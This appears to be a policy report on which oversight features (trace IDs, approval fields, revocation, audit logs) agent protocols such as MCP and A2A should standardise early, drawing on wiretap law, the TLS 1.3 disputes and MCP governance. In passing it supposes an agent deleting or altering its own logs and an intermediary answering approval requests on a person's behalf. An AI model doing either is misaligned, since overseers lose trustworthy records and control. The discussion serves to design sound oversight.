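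Bucknall and colleagues' history includes one quick change, though they do not use it as evidence. ARPANET, the US Defense Department network from which the internet grew, ran on an earlier protocol called NCP until 1 January 1983, when its operators permanently disabled NCP and required every computer on the network to use TCP/IP. ARPANET was small and had a single sponsor that could insist on the change, whereas MCP's maintainers cannot switch off an old version on other people's servers.

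## What happened when monitoring was built into networks

Since the 1990s, US law has required telephone companies to build networks that police can wiretap with a court order. Web encryption had a similar but accidental opening for many years, and banks used it to inspect their own traffic. Intruders later misused the telephone systems, and equipment that inspected web traffic delayed a major improvement in encryption. Monitoring built in from the start can itself cause harm, and people who rely on it will resist its removal.

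### Wiretap access by law

In the early 1990s the FBI asked Congress for help because digital equipment was making phone calls harder to tap, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*. Congress passed the act of that name, known as CALEA, in October 1994. The U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements* sets out what a phone company must be able to do once the government has a court order or other legal authority:

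- isolate one customer's calls and let the government intercept them, without including anyone else's
- provide information that identifies each call, such as the numbers involved
- deliver both in a form that the government can send on to its own premises
- do all this unobtrusively, while protecting the privacy of other customers

The law requires companies to be able to intercept communications, but officials may not demand a particular design or ban a new service. A company doesn't have to decrypt what its customers encrypted themselves. The U.S. Code's *Systems security and integrity* also requires one of the company's own employees to act to start each interception, so police should not be able to start one alone.

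A company that follows a suitable industry standard counts as complying with the law. Industry groups wrote one such standard, J-STD-025, which the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA) describes as a "safe harbor". It defines the features a company needs and the interfaces for delivering calls to police. The FBI thought it left out capabilities that the law required. The FCC (1999) partly agreed, and ordered companies to implement the whole standard plus six of the nine additions that the FBI and the Justice Department wanted. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* notes that the FCC extended the deadline from October 1998 to June 2000 because companies could not get the equipment they needed.

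Congress did not require companies to modify equipment installed by the start of 1995 until they replaced it or gave it a major upgrade, unless the government paid for the changes. This spared them a sudden changeover. The same rule would work less well for agents, because phone switches eventually wear out and have to be replaced, but the owner of an MCP server can leave it on an old version indefinitely.

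Congress had exempted "information services" from the duty, but in 2006 a federal appeals court upheld an FCC decision that gave broadband providers and internet phone companies similar obligations.

### Why the IETF refused

The IETF faced the same question in 1999, when engineers working on internet telephony asked whether to add interception features. Its leaders opened a public debate. In *The IETF's position on technology to support legal intercept*, they asked whether another body would standardise the features anyway, and whether the IETF could make them more secure and easier to audit. Nearly 500 people joined the mailing list, and 29 spoke at a meeting in Washington. Few strongly supported the features and many opposed them, but a sizable share of the audience abstained.

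In *IETF Policy on Wiretapping*, the IETF (2000) declined to consider wiretapping requirements when writing its standards. It took no position on whether wiretapping is moral, partly because its members disagreed, but gave practical reasons for its decision. Wiretap laws differ between countries, so a worldwide body is poorly placed to write one country's rules into a protocol. Interception would make protocols more complicated, and complicated protocols tend to have more security flaws. The IETF also doubted the features would achieve much, since ordinary diagnostic tools can already copy unencrypted traffic and a technically competent criminal can use encryption.

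The most fundamental objection is that a wiretap has to work without alerting its target, so designers must include a function that can release messages without the sender's knowledge. The system can then protect privacy only while nobody uses that function, and users can't tell whether anyone is using it. The IETF concluded that the function makes a system less secure even when it isn't being used.

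This refusal kept interception out of the IETF's standards, but vendors still built it into equipment. In 2004 Cisco, which makes network hardware, published its interception design in the IETF's document series. The IETF's steering group added a note referring readers to the refusal for the reasons such designs are left to individual vendors. Publishing the design was consistent with the policy, which favoured describing these systems openly so that outsiders could look for weaknesses.

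### Misuse in Greece and the United States

For several months in 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used interception functions in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to more than 100 mobile phones. The targets included the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and cabinet members. Vodafone was not using those functions for lawful wiretaps at the time, so the case supports the IETF's claim about idle functions. It also shows how a feature that some governments demand can reach places where nobody asked for it, because manufacturers sell similar equipment in many countries.

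In late 2024 US officials disclosed that the hacking group Salt Typhoon, which they link to the Chinese government, had broken into several American phone companies. China denies involvement. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency said in November that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and obtained the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The agencies said the hackers had also copied information that police had requested under court orders. Such information can reveal whom the police are watching, which a foreign intelligence service would want to know.

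These two cases don't settle whether CALEA was a mistake. Police have made thousands of lawful wiretaps since 1994, and nobody knows how many crimes would have gone unsolved without them. Phone companies would hold call records even without the law, so only part of the Salt Typhoon damage is due to interception systems. But the harm went far beyond the suspects whose calls police had permission to hear, and customers could not choose a phone company without the feature.

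### What banks lost in TLS 1.3

Many banks monitored traffic between their own computers by using a weakness in older versions of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. In a method called RSA key exchange, the client chose a secret and encrypted it with the server's long-term public key. Anyone with the matching private key could recover the secret and read the whole session, even from a recording made years earlier. A bank could give a monitoring device its private key and a copy of the traffic, and read everything without slowing the connection.

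TLS 1.3, published in 2018, removed this method. It relies mainly on Diffie-Hellman key exchange. In its simplest form, everyone knows a number g. The client picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ, and the server picks b and sends gᵇ, with all the arithmetic done modulo a large prime. Each can then compute the same key, because (gᵃ)ᵇ = (gᵇ)ᵃ, but an eavesdropper who sees only gᵃ and gᵇ can't feasibly do so. If both sides discard a and b afterwards, a thief who later steals the server's long-term key still can't read old recordings. This property, called forward secrecy, also prevents a bank's monitoring device from reading the traffic, because the device has only the long-term key.

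In September 2016 Andrew Kennedy of BITS, the technology policy division of a US financial trade group, asked the IETF's working group to delay TLS 1.3. BITS represented about 100 of the 150 largest US financial companies. Kennedy wrote that nearly all of them used decryption to find malware, stop data leaks, detect fraud and trace faults through layers of equipment. The law also required them to keep readable records of what certain employees, such as brokers, wrote to others. In a later message, *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3*, Kennedy (2016) explained that a firm could dismiss an employee who evaded its controls but would still be liable for the missing record.

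Kennedy considered three alternatives and found fault with each:

| Alternative | Kennedy's objection |
|---|---|
| Monitoring software on every computer | It is hard to keep running everywhere, and a supervised employee could tamper with it |
| Exporting the temporary key for each connection | Busy servers have too many connections, and nobody knows beforehand which will matter |
| A device that decrypts and re-encrypts traffic | It adds delay, more keys to manage and another point of failure |

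*TLS security and data centre monitoring* (APNIC, 2017) reported that data-centre operators outside banking shared the worry. Russ Housley, a former IETF chair who was advising financial companies, told Intellectual Property Watch (2018) that the new encryption would prevent firms from using their current monitoring tools.

The cryptographer Kenny Paterson (2016) told Kennedy no, because the group was trying to build a more secure internet, and added that the group had dropped the old method from the specification about a dozen drafts earlier. Another participant, Rich Salz, noted in *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3* (2016) that anyone could take part by joining a mailing list. The banks had relied on this feature for legally required oversight, but its designers had no obligation to them, and few banks were following the group's work when the designers removed it.

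The digital rights group EFF made the fullest case against an exception. It warned that public websites might adopt a weaker option, deliberately or by mistake, and expose billions of people. It also argued that a firm that controls its servers can record messages there instead, and can leave out passwords and other data it should never keep. This would work well for most troubleshooting and security work, but it doesn't fully address Kennedy's point about employees who control the computer that keeps the record.

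BITS then turned to ETSI, a European standards organisation. ETSI (2018) published a variant called eTLS for connections where one organisation controls both ends. The server reuses the same b and shares it with the monitoring device, which sees gᵃ in the traffic and computes (gᵃ)ᵇ. Anyone who steals b can do the same for every conversation that used it. ETSI's *CYBER; Middlebox Security Protocol; Part 3* (2018) warned that without such an option, firms might block TLS 1.3 altogether and push users back to older, less secure protocols.

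Ordinary TLS 1.3 clients can connect to an eTLS server without modification. ETSI therefore had the server's certificate show that monitoring was possible, but a client benefits only if it looks for that information. In a 2018 statement, the IETF's security directors objected that the fixed key made eTLS a different protocol and that the name would mislead people. ETSI's *CYBER; Middlebox Security Protocol; Part 3* (2019) calls the protocol Enterprise Transport Security instead.

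The dispute ended in a practical compromise nine years after Kennedy's letter. *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* (Newhouse, 2025) describes several working systems that let firms read their own traffic, live or afterwards, while complying with TLS 1.3. A draft of the guide (Souppaya, Wells and colleagues, 2025) lists staff of JPMorgan Chase and U.S. Bank among its contributors, and Housley is one of its authors. Kennedy had been too pessimistic about the alternatives, but the concern was real, since NIST acknowledges that some organisations had trouble moving to TLS 1.3. Relying on older versions is also becoming less of an option for new protocols, because *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3* (Salz and Aviram, 2026) made the requirement in its title an IETF rule in January 2026.

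### How inspection devices delayed the upgrade

While banks were arguing about what they would no longer be able to see, browser makers found that other inspection equipment was breaking TLS 1.3 connections. In *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet*, Nick Sullivan of the network company Cloudflare traces the problem to how programs agree on a version. A client announces the newest version it supports, and the server should answer with the newest version both support. Many servers had never received a version number higher than their own and dropped the connection instead of answering. In many measurements, more than 3 percent of servers failed this way.

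The designers worked around the faulty servers by announcing TLS 1.2 in the usual place and listing TLS 1.3 in an extension, which older servers ignored. In February 2017, Chrome and Firefox tested TLS 1.3 with some users. Connections still failed, this time because devices in office and mobile networks were inspecting or filtering the traffic. Some of these devices required fields that had been in every version for 20 years but that TLS 1.3 had dropped.

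The remedy was a fuller disguise. Engineers put the obsolete fields back, with no real function, so that a TLS 1.3 connection looked like TLS 1.2 to the devices. The table compares how often connections succeeded:

| Browser test | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, before the fuller disguise | 97.8% | 96.1% |
| Chrome, before the fuller disguise | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Firefox, with the fuller disguise | 98.42% | 98.37% |
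| Chrome, with the fuller disguise | 98.6% | 98.8% |

Browsers could have hidden the failures by retrying with an older version, as they had done during an earlier upgrade. But an attacker on the route can fake a failure to force both sides to use weak encryption. In 2014 researchers showed how serious this danger was by publishing POODLE, an attack on a 1990s protocol that browsers still fell back to. David Benjamin (2018), in *Intent to Implement and Ship*, told other Chrome developers that TLS 1.3 would have shipped two years earlier if they had not insisted on protection against such downgrades. The inspection devices therefore only partly caused the delay. Faulty servers also contributed, and browser makers chose to wait rather than risk downgrade attacks.

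Even the finished version had trouble with a Cisco firewall, which mishandled one field and set off the new downgrade protection. Benjamin's team had reported the fault in December 2017, and Cisco planned to release a fix in August 2018. Most customers would then have to install it themselves.

Sullivan blames the device makers only in part. They tested against the traffic they could see, which had looked the same for years. They had no sign of their mistake until a new version arrived, and by then their devices were widely used.

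### Exercising the parts that need to change

Engineers compare an unused protocol feature to a hinge that rusts shut. *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020) describes a way to prevent this. A client adds a meaningless value to the list of versions or features it offers. A correctly built server ignores the value, while a faulty one breaks the connection, so its developer finds the mistake before it spreads widely.

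The specification makes the method hard to cheat. It reserves 16 meaningless version numbers, for example, and clients should choose among them at random so that developers don't simply program their servers to ignore one. A client should not retry without the value after a failure, since that would hide the fault. Benjamin also suggests that clients keep the same choice for a while, perhaps one software release, because intermittent faults are easy to miss.

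Thomson and Pauly think this technique helps but is superficial, because it tests only whether a program tolerates something new (*Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*, 2021). Real use is a more reliable way to keep extension mechanisms working. Email software handles unfamiliar header lines well because it meets new ones all the time. Internet telephony copied this design with less success because many of its networks contain intermediate devices that don't pass on fields they don't recognise, so new features have to wait until somebody updates those devices.

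A protocol extension that has become unreliable can sometimes be made usable again. Thomson and Pauly describe an extension to the internet's domain name system that so many servers handled incorrectly that other programs began switching it off and trying again. In 2019 the main operators removed this workaround together on an agreed date. This took an enormous effort, and a small number of sites became unreachable for most users.

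Thomson and Pauly also recommend encryption to keep intermediate devices from interfering. A device can't come to depend on a field it can't read. This puts two parts of oversight capacity in conflict, because leaving messages readable for a monitor can make it harder to add a safeguard later.

### What carries over to agent gateways

If MCP's maintainers later add a field that names the person who approved a purchase, firm A's gateway, installed in 2026, might pass the field on, reject the whole request or delete the field. Firm A would soon notice rejected requests. Deletion is worse for an auditor because firm D's server would receive a normal-looking request with no sign that anyone had approved it.

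A few faulty gateways could stop such a field from being adopted. If 2 percent of gateways rejected it and each request passed through three, about 6 percent of requests would fail (1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.06). Chrome's success rate fell by the same amount in the test that delayed TLS 1.3.

MCP's official software kits could occasionally send a harmless made-up field, much as browsers do. But some gateways will block unknown fields on purpose, because such a field could carry customer data out of the firm or deliver hostile instructions to a model. Thomson and Pauly leave deliberate blocking out of their analysis. A bank might reasonably accept slower upgrades in return for tighter control, but its gateway could instead log unfamiliar fields and pass on the short ones.

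Other parts of the TLS case don't apply to agent gateways. The banks' devices read a copy of traffic between two other machines, so with better encryption they could no longer read it. An agent gateway takes part in the connection. A's client connects to it explicitly, and the gateway makes its own connection to D, so it can work with the strongest encryption available. Firm A can also keep records in its host application, which fits Preuß Mattsson's (2024) view that firms should meet any need for visibility at the ends of a connection, with authentication and as little data as possible.

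Kennedy's objection to that approach may be stronger for agents than it was for brokers. An agent that can run commands on the computer that stores its logs might change or delete them. A gateway on a separate machine gives A a second record that the agent can't easily reach.

That gateway is also an attractive target. Schneier on Security's *The NSA Warns of TLS Inspection* (2019) quotes the US National Security Agency's warning that attackers can concentrate their efforts on the point where a firm decrypts its traffic. An agent gateway may also hold access tokens for dozens of tools, so someone who took it over could spend A's money as well as read its messages.

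### Monitoring by the operator and access by outsiders

The IETF's definition of wiretapping distinguishes A's gateway from the systems that CALEA requires. Under that definition, a message is wiretapped only if a third party receives it without the sender or any recipient knowing, the sender expects it to stay private, and the third party is deliberately targeting the sender or a recipient. A knows about its own gateway, so the gateway is not a wiretap, although A's employees may have a fair complaint if nobody told them about it.

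| Arrangement | Who knows about it | What the protocol has to provide | What an intruder might get |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own gateway | A, and any staff it informs | Messages that the gateway can read | A's messages, and perhaps its access tokens |
| Records that an investigator requests later | The firm that supplies them | Shared identifiers and stable formats | Whatever that firm has stored |
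| Hidden live access | The investigator, and perhaps a hosting company | A function that works without alerting A or B | Live messages at any firm with the function |

The investigator of the Munich booking needs only the records that A, B and C already hold, and all three firms can know about the request. Some criminal investigations need secrecy, but a court can often order B to supply its records without telling A, and this requires no special function in A2A. Such an order is slower than a live tap and fails if B is the suspect, though C or the company that hosts B's agent may then have useful evidence.

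A hidden function in a shared agent protocol would probably be more dangerous than the one in phone networks. Phone companies are fairly few and have security staff, whereas thousands of small developers run MCP servers. Many of them have already struggled to implement permission checks. A flaw in one development kit could also appear in every server built with it.

Stored records also carry risks. The Salt Typhoon hackers took ordinary call records along with the wiretap information. A rule that made every firm keep its agents' full messages for ten years would give intruders a lot to steal. Trace identifiers reveal much less by themselves, so firms could keep those for years and delete most of the messages sooner.

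## Which oversight features to fix early and which to leave open

A safeguard can come too late, as encryption did on the web, or come early in a form that causes harm, as wiretap functions did in phone networks. People who design and study agent protocols disagree about which mistake to worry about more. Some want MCP and A2A to include safeguards before many more firms build on them. Others would leave oversight to the programs at each end of a connection, or wait until people know what overseers need. The best choice probably differs by feature.

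### Build safeguards in before they become expensive

One reason to act early is that people judge a price against what they already have. Bucknall and colleagues point out that users with an insecure protocol may refuse to pay extra for a secure one, even if they would have paid its full price with no alternative available. If firm B had needed to pass on trace identifiers from its first day, it would probably treat the work as a normal cost of selling to agents, whereas the same work would look like a new burden if it were first required in 2028.

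Bucknall and colleagues add that free tools, better defaults and government mandates can spread a safeguard only once the protocol defines it. Protocols don't yet define many critical security features, such as the receipts for delegated tasks that A2A lacks.

Others share this view. In *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends changes to the protocol itself as well as safer ways to use it. Chan and colleagues want shared systems that identify agents and reverse their actions. *Collaborative Agentic AI Needs Interoperability Across Ecosystems* (2025) calls for a minimal common foundation before agents split into incompatible groups. Its four parts are messaging, a common way to interact, state management and discovery, none of which is specifically for oversight. An early agreement on how agents connect could therefore still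 leave out the safeguards.

Acting early works best when engineers already have a good design. HTTPS was ready in 2000, and the web would have been safer if sites had adopted it then. Nobody has an equally complete design for recording why an agent did something.

### Keep the protocol thin

A long tradition in network design holds that the network should do little and leave the rest to the programs at its ends. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, explain why with the example of a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The first computer's disk might misread the file, the network might lose part of it, or software on the second computer might write it incorrectly. The network can check only its own part of the transfer. The receiving program can read the finished copy back from the disk, calculate a checksum (a short number that almost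 always changes if the data changes) and have the sender compare it with the original's. Since this final check also catches the network's errors, a perfectly reliable network would only reduce how often the copy has to be retried.

Saltzer and colleagues conclude that if a function needs the knowledge and help of the programs at the ends, the network can't fully provide it alone, though a partial version in the network may improve performance.

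People may mistake a partial check for a complete one. At MIT, several local networks checked data as it travelled between gateways but not while a gateway was storing it. Programmers assumed the network was protecting their files. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time corrupted the source files of an operating system. The owners had to find the errors by comparing the files with old printouts.

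Much of agent oversight fits this reasoning. Firm A knows that its employee asked for March, so A's host can detect that a search for April is a mistake. Neither MCP nor firm D's flight-search server can do this. Confirming a cancellation is similar. ARPANET sent a confirmation when it delivered a message, but this was of little help to programs that depended on whether the other computer had acted on the message. B's server can likewise confirm that it received A's cancellation request, but A still won't know whether firm C has returned the money.

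The Model Context Protocol (MCP) divides the work in a similar way. It makes the host responsible for enforcing security policies and consent. Its designers want servers to be "extremely easy to build", and each new duty for servers would make them harder to build. Firms can add stronger controls of their own. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, for instance, specifies a gateway that intercepts each tool call, limits how often an agent can make one, and handles approvals. The gateway must refuse the call if any of these parts fails. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the largest gains in agents' reliability come from the software around the model, which can also limit and record what the agent does.

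The drawback is that protection depends on each developer. Akamai, which sells network security, says MCP's July 2026 revision removed several old risks but complains that developers must now build critical security boundaries themselves.

A thin protocol also depends on the programs at the ends to perform the functions it leaves out. Saltzer and colleagues would advise programs to check their own file transfers, but Moors explains in *A critical review of “End-to-end arguments in system design”* that most leave this to TCP, because TCP runs on the same computer, which people trust more than the network. Moors concludes that the right place for a function depends on whom people trust to perform it. A trusts its own host, so the host is a good place for A's approval screens. But B controls one of the ends, and an investigator may not trust B.

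Saltzer and colleagues allow for this, saying that a network might encrypt all traffic automatically in case a misbehaving user or program tries to send out information it should not. Their reasoning is therefore a good guide to how a firm should supervise its own agents, but it gives little support for leaving B in charge of evidence about B's mistakes.

### Wait until the need is clear

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they understand the effects, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge concluded that people should choose technologies they can still correct after they spread, whereas those who favour waiting stress the difficulty of foresight.

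OSI, the family of network standards that lost to TCP/IP, is the usual warning against fixing too much too early. Bucknall and colleagues explain that its committees, with delegates from national standards bodies, tried to complete the specifications before anyone had built working versions. To satisfy competing interests, the committees made the standards so complex that vendors struggled to build products that worked together. The IETF required a working implementation with each proposal and revised its standards as people used them.

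OSI is better evidence against fixing a large, untested design than against fixing anything early. Its committees were also slow, which gave TCP/IP years to gain users. One small part of OSI, the X.509 format for digital certificates, outlived nearly everything else and remains fundamental to internet security.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are cautious about adding features. Their *Design Principles* treats every addition as permanent, on the grounds that a feature can be added later but not removed. They prefer to standardise methods that several developers have already used successfully, and they try not to add permanent features to compensate for weaknesses that will soon disappear as models improve. Even so, they removed the option to send several requests in one message just one release after adding it.

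This caution makes more sense for convenience features than for safeguards. A refused safeguard can still be added to the specification later, but by then developers will have published thousands of servers without it, which makes adding it harder. Better models also won't remove the need for every safeguard. Even if a future model never confuses March with April, an investigator will still need to know who authorised a payment.

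### An illustrative choice about audit records

Invented numbers can show what each approach depends on. Suppose MCP's maintainers are considering a standard audit format for recording who authorised an action and what happened. The right format would be worth 100 if every system used it.

If the maintainers fix the format now, they have a 40 percent chance of choosing the right one. A wrong choice is worth −20, because firms pay to keep records that nobody can use. If the maintainers wait, they will certainly find the right format, but only a share x of systems will adopt it. They could also require an audit field now and revise its contents later. This subtracts 5 from the value, because it adds work and complicates the specification, but it lets 80 percent of systems adopt the right format once the maintainers know it.

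| Choice | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the whole format now | 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 20 | 28 |
| Wait for the right format | 100 × x | 100x |
| Require a field now, revise its contents later | 0.8 × 100 − 5 | 75 |

Waiting is better than fixing the format now if more than 28 percent of systems eventually adopt the right format, but it is better than requiring a revisable field only if more than 75 percent do.

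The value of fixing the format now depends mostly on the chance of choosing correctly. If a wrong choice did no harm, the average would rise only from 28 to 40. If the chance of being right doubled to 80 percent, the average would rise to 76, slightly above that of the revisable field. Maintainers should therefore fix a whole feature when they are confident of its design.

The calculation also assumes that nobody can correct a wrong format. If a share x of systems could still switch to the right one, fixing the format now would be worth 28 + 60x, and waiting would be better only if x exceeded 70 percent. Fewer systems might switch away from a wrong format, though, because their owners would have to replace something they had already paid for.

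The case for leaving an oversight feature to a later revision depends on what share of servers eventually adopts that revision. About 27 percent of the public servers that researchers could test accepted MCP's July revision after four months, but the eventual share could be much higher. AI may raise it, since *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) argues that agents make connecting systems much cheaper. However, lower costs give a company no reason to adopt records that help its customers sue it, so adoption could easily be lower for audit features than for features that customers want.

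The revisable field is worth including only if it raises eventual adoption by more than five percentage points. It could do so because programs would already send the field, check for it and pass it on, so switching to a new format would be a smaller change. If 76 percent of systems would have adopted the right format without the field, the maintainers should leave it out.

The calculation also leaves out the value lost while the maintainers look for the right format. If good records produce their value evenly over ten years and the search takes three of those years, waiting is worth 70x, the revisable field 51x, and fixing the format now still 28x. If the search took six years, fixing the format now would be slightly better than the revisable field, even with a 60 percent chance of being wrong.

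### How five features compare

How much of an oversight feature to fix early in the standard depends partly on three properties. If the need for the feature is stable, an early choice is more likely to be right. If the feature fails when even one party leaves it out, voluntary adoption will achieve little. If firms can add the feature above the protocol, in their hosts, gateways or contracts, waiting does less harm.

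| Feature | Is the need stable? | Does one missing party spoil it? | Can firms add it above the protocol? | What to fix now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace links | Yes, and so is the format | Yes, for every later step | Only inside a firm or by agreement | All of it |
| Identifiers | Yes, but the best form is uncertain | Partly, since that party's actions lose their source | Only inside a firm or by agreement | A required field for the responsible operator |
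| Revocation | Yes | Yes, if that party still honours the permission | Partly | An expiry time and a way to check whether a permission is still valid |
| Human approval | People will want to refuse some actions, but which ones will change | Yes, if a question has to pass through several firms | The screen, but not the route between firms | The route, and a record of who or what answered |
| Log content | No | No, since each log is useful alone | Yes | Very little |

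**Trace links** are the best candidate for an early requirement. A trace identifier is a long number in an already stable format, so its designers have little to get wrong. A can't make B pass the number on to C, but if the core protocol required it, C's server would have grounds to refuse calls that lack the number. The main design risk is privacy, and programs can limit that risk by choosing a new random number for each task.

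**Identifiers** are harder because people agree on the need for them but not on their form. An investigator will always want to know which firm operated an agent, but whether the agent should have one permanent identifier or several temporary ones depends on unsettled privacy questions. Model Context Protocol's roadmap lists agent identity among the topics still under discussion. The protocol's maintainers could require a field for the responsible operator now and allow several kinds of identifier in it.

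The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has already fixed one rule about identity. Suppose C's payment tool passes requests on to a bank, and clients give C an access token that the bank issued. MCP's *Security Best Practices* (2025) warns that a server in C's position can't tell its clients apart, and that clients may be able to get around its limits and monitoring. MCP therefore forbids servers from accepting such tokens and passing them on. The rule is safe to fix early because it works with almost any form of identifier.

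**Revocation**, the withdrawal of a permission, also meets a lasting need. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that permissions in MCP may extend across several systems and organisations. Each of them must be notified when a permission ends. An expiry time makes this depend less on one system forwarding the withdrawal to the next, but the receiving system must check the time, so the protocol should require that check. The length of a permission can stay open, since a bank and a travel agency will want different limits.

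Platforms can provide another kind of revocation. Stanley's *MCP security isn't inevitable* describes Microsoft's plans for a registry of MCP servers on Windows, which would require signed code. Microsoft could then withdraw its approval of a harmful server. This would protect people who use the registry, but it wouldn't stop B's agent from spending under a permission A had already given. A2A offers no general remedy for a bad agent either. Kang and Diponegoro note that an agent exists simply because someone has published its Agent Card, and that the protocol has no step for removing one.

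The parts of **human approval** need different treatment. The screen where a person approves actions belongs in the host, as Saltzer and colleagues' reasoning suggests, because the host has the person's original request. But when C needs approval for a €2,900 charge, the question has to go back through B to A, and B can bypass the person by answering it. MCP and A2A already let programs send such questions. They could usefully add a field that records whether a person or an automatic rule gave the answer. C would have to rely on what B or A reports until someone develops a reliable proof of human presence.

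The situations that require approval are still changing because agents increasingly work with nobody watching. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) developers faced this in November 2026, when they published a draft extension for sending files. The host asks the user before it sends a file, but if no user is present, the agent follows its policy (Model Context Protocol, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, 2026, and the project's other posts that month). A rule that always required a person's approval would make such unattended work impossible.

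Strict approval requirements can also discourage developers. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* lists human approval among the reasons Sampling, the feature for requesting text from a client's model, was complex to implement. That complexity contributed to its low adoption. The list also includes choosing models and handling security, so approval alone was probably not decisive.

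The case for an early standard is weakest for **log content**. Which details are useful depends on what agents can do, so a list written in 2026 might omit what matters most in 2029. A firm's log is useful to it even if other firms keep none, and each firm can change its own log without anyone else's agreement. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that people who run MCP servers still ask whether such records belong in the protocol or in ordinary application logs. A fixed format can also easily serve the wrong purpose. MCP's retired Logging feature, for example, suited debugging better than investigations.

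Comparison between firms is the exception, because an agency looking for the wrong-month error in thousands of bookings needs a few details, such as the time, the tool and the result, in the same form from every supplier. Regulators could start by specifying those details for the sectors they supervise, and the protocol could adopt them if they prove useful.

### The objection to an open field

If a standard requires a field without defining its contents, the field may never hold anything useful. Programs can check that a field is present, but they can't enforce a meaning that nobody has defined. B could write "approved" in an approval field for every purchase and still comply. Customers seeing this might assume that somebody had checked, as the programmers at MIT assumed that the network was protecting their files. They would then have less reason to demand real records, so a meaningless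 audit field could be worse than none.

The delay also helps the firms that least want to be audited. Suppose the maintainers require the field in 2027 but plan to decide its contents in 2030. By then, B may have many more customers, and it will have built its software around an empty field. It will resist any contents that could expose its mistakes. Making the field revisable leaves this dispute unresolved and may make it harder for supporters of auditing to win.

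Experience with MCP and A2A partly supports the objection. MCP's Roots feature let a client tell a server which folders to work in, but servers could ignore it. Few clients supported Roots and few servers relied on it, and the maintainers cited its vague meaning when they deprecated it. A2A lets anyone define extensions that add data, operations and task states. Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had proposed a governance extension in more than six months, although they did not count the Traceability extension as one. Roots and A2A extensions were both optional, so they are imperfect comparisons for a required field. A required field would at least appear in every message, but its meaning could still be as vague as that of Roots.

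If only 30 percent of systems in the worked example ever put the right contents in the field, its value would fall from 75 to 25, below the value of fixing an uncertain format now. The objection therefore rules out a completely open field, but it is weaker against a field that is useful from the start.

The July revision of Model Context Protocol contains a good example to follow. It requires every result to have a `resultType` field, with one defined value for a finished result and another for when the server needs more information to continue. Programs must read the field to work properly, so it is unlikely to decay the way unused extension points do. Older servers that don't send the field still work because clients treat their results as finished.

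An approval field could begin with similarly few values: "person", "automatic rule" and "unknown", but it would need a different rule for older programs. A client can safely assume that an ordinary result is finished, but assuming that a missing approval meant "person" would create false evidence of human approval. Missing approvals should count as "unknown", and C could refuse large payments marked "unknown".

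The maintainers could also set a date for the next decision. They now plan to publish a revision every March and September, and the next is due on 30 March 2027. Accepted proposals must usually be final two and a half months before a release, so the deadline for that revision is mid-January. The release on 28 September 2027 is a more realistic target for a new required field. The maintainers could publish it with its first few values and commit to reviewing them in March 2028, before many more firms had built software that ignored the field's contents.

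## Who decides what the protocols require

A small group of core maintainers must approve any new required field in MCP, and either of the two lead maintainers can veto it. Public bodies have no vote on MCP's text. They can impose duties on firms that build or use agents and choose which agents to buy, but most of their work on agents so far is voluntary.

### How MCP approves a change

When Model Context Protocol (2025) set up its formal process, it invited anyone to propose a change. An official at a consumer protection agency who wanted every tool call to carry a trace identifier, for example, could start a discussion at once. But according to Model Context Protocol's page on contributor roles, only project members can open a pull request, which is a formal request to merge new text into the specification. Becoming a member takes two to three months of active participation, at least one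 accepted contribution and the support of people who already hold a role.

The Model Context Protocol's six core maintainers meet every two weeks to vote on proposals, and any change that breaks existing programs needs their approval. The two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, both work at Anthropic. Delimarsky became a lead in April 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The leads can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers. They hold the role for life, and if one leaves, the other picks the successor.

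Only a lead can propose a change to these rules, and the change then needs approval from two-thirds of the core maintainers and from LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company. The core maintainers can therefore block a change that would give the leads more power, but they can't propose one that would reduce the leads' power. This check is weak, since the leads could replace the core maintainers. Other projects have stronger checks. In PyTorch, a software library for machine learning, a large enough majority of core maintainers can remove the lead. In Kubernetes, which manages programs across many computers, active contributors elect the steering committee's members to two-year terms.

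The Model Context Protocol's (MCP) rules are meant to limit company influence. According to its governance page, roles belong to individuals and no company has a reserved seat. Maintainers are supposed to put the project ahead of their employers. A core maintainer who settles a dispute inside a working group can't share an employer with either side, although that rule doesn't apply to votes on the specification. But Bucknall and colleagues found in October 2026 that every lead and core maintainer worked for one of the same eight companies. The list of maintainers was the same on 3 December.

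### The foundation's eight top members

Those eight companies are the platinum members of the Agentic AI Foundation: AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The foundation's charter allows no more than eight, so a ninth company can't buy a platinum membership. Platinum members hold nearly all the seats on the governing board and the technical committee. The dues below come from the Agentic AI Foundation's membership page and apply to organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation.

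| Tier | Dues | Governing board | Technical committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | 8 seats | 8 seats |
| Gold | $200,000 | 1 shared seat | None |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000 | None | None |
| Associate (nonprofits, universities, governments) | Free | None | None |

The foundation had 305 members in October 2026, according to Agentic AI Foundation (2026), so fewer than 3 percent of them fill 16 of the 17 seats. One of MCP's lead maintainers chairs the technical committee, and an MCP core maintainer is co-chair.

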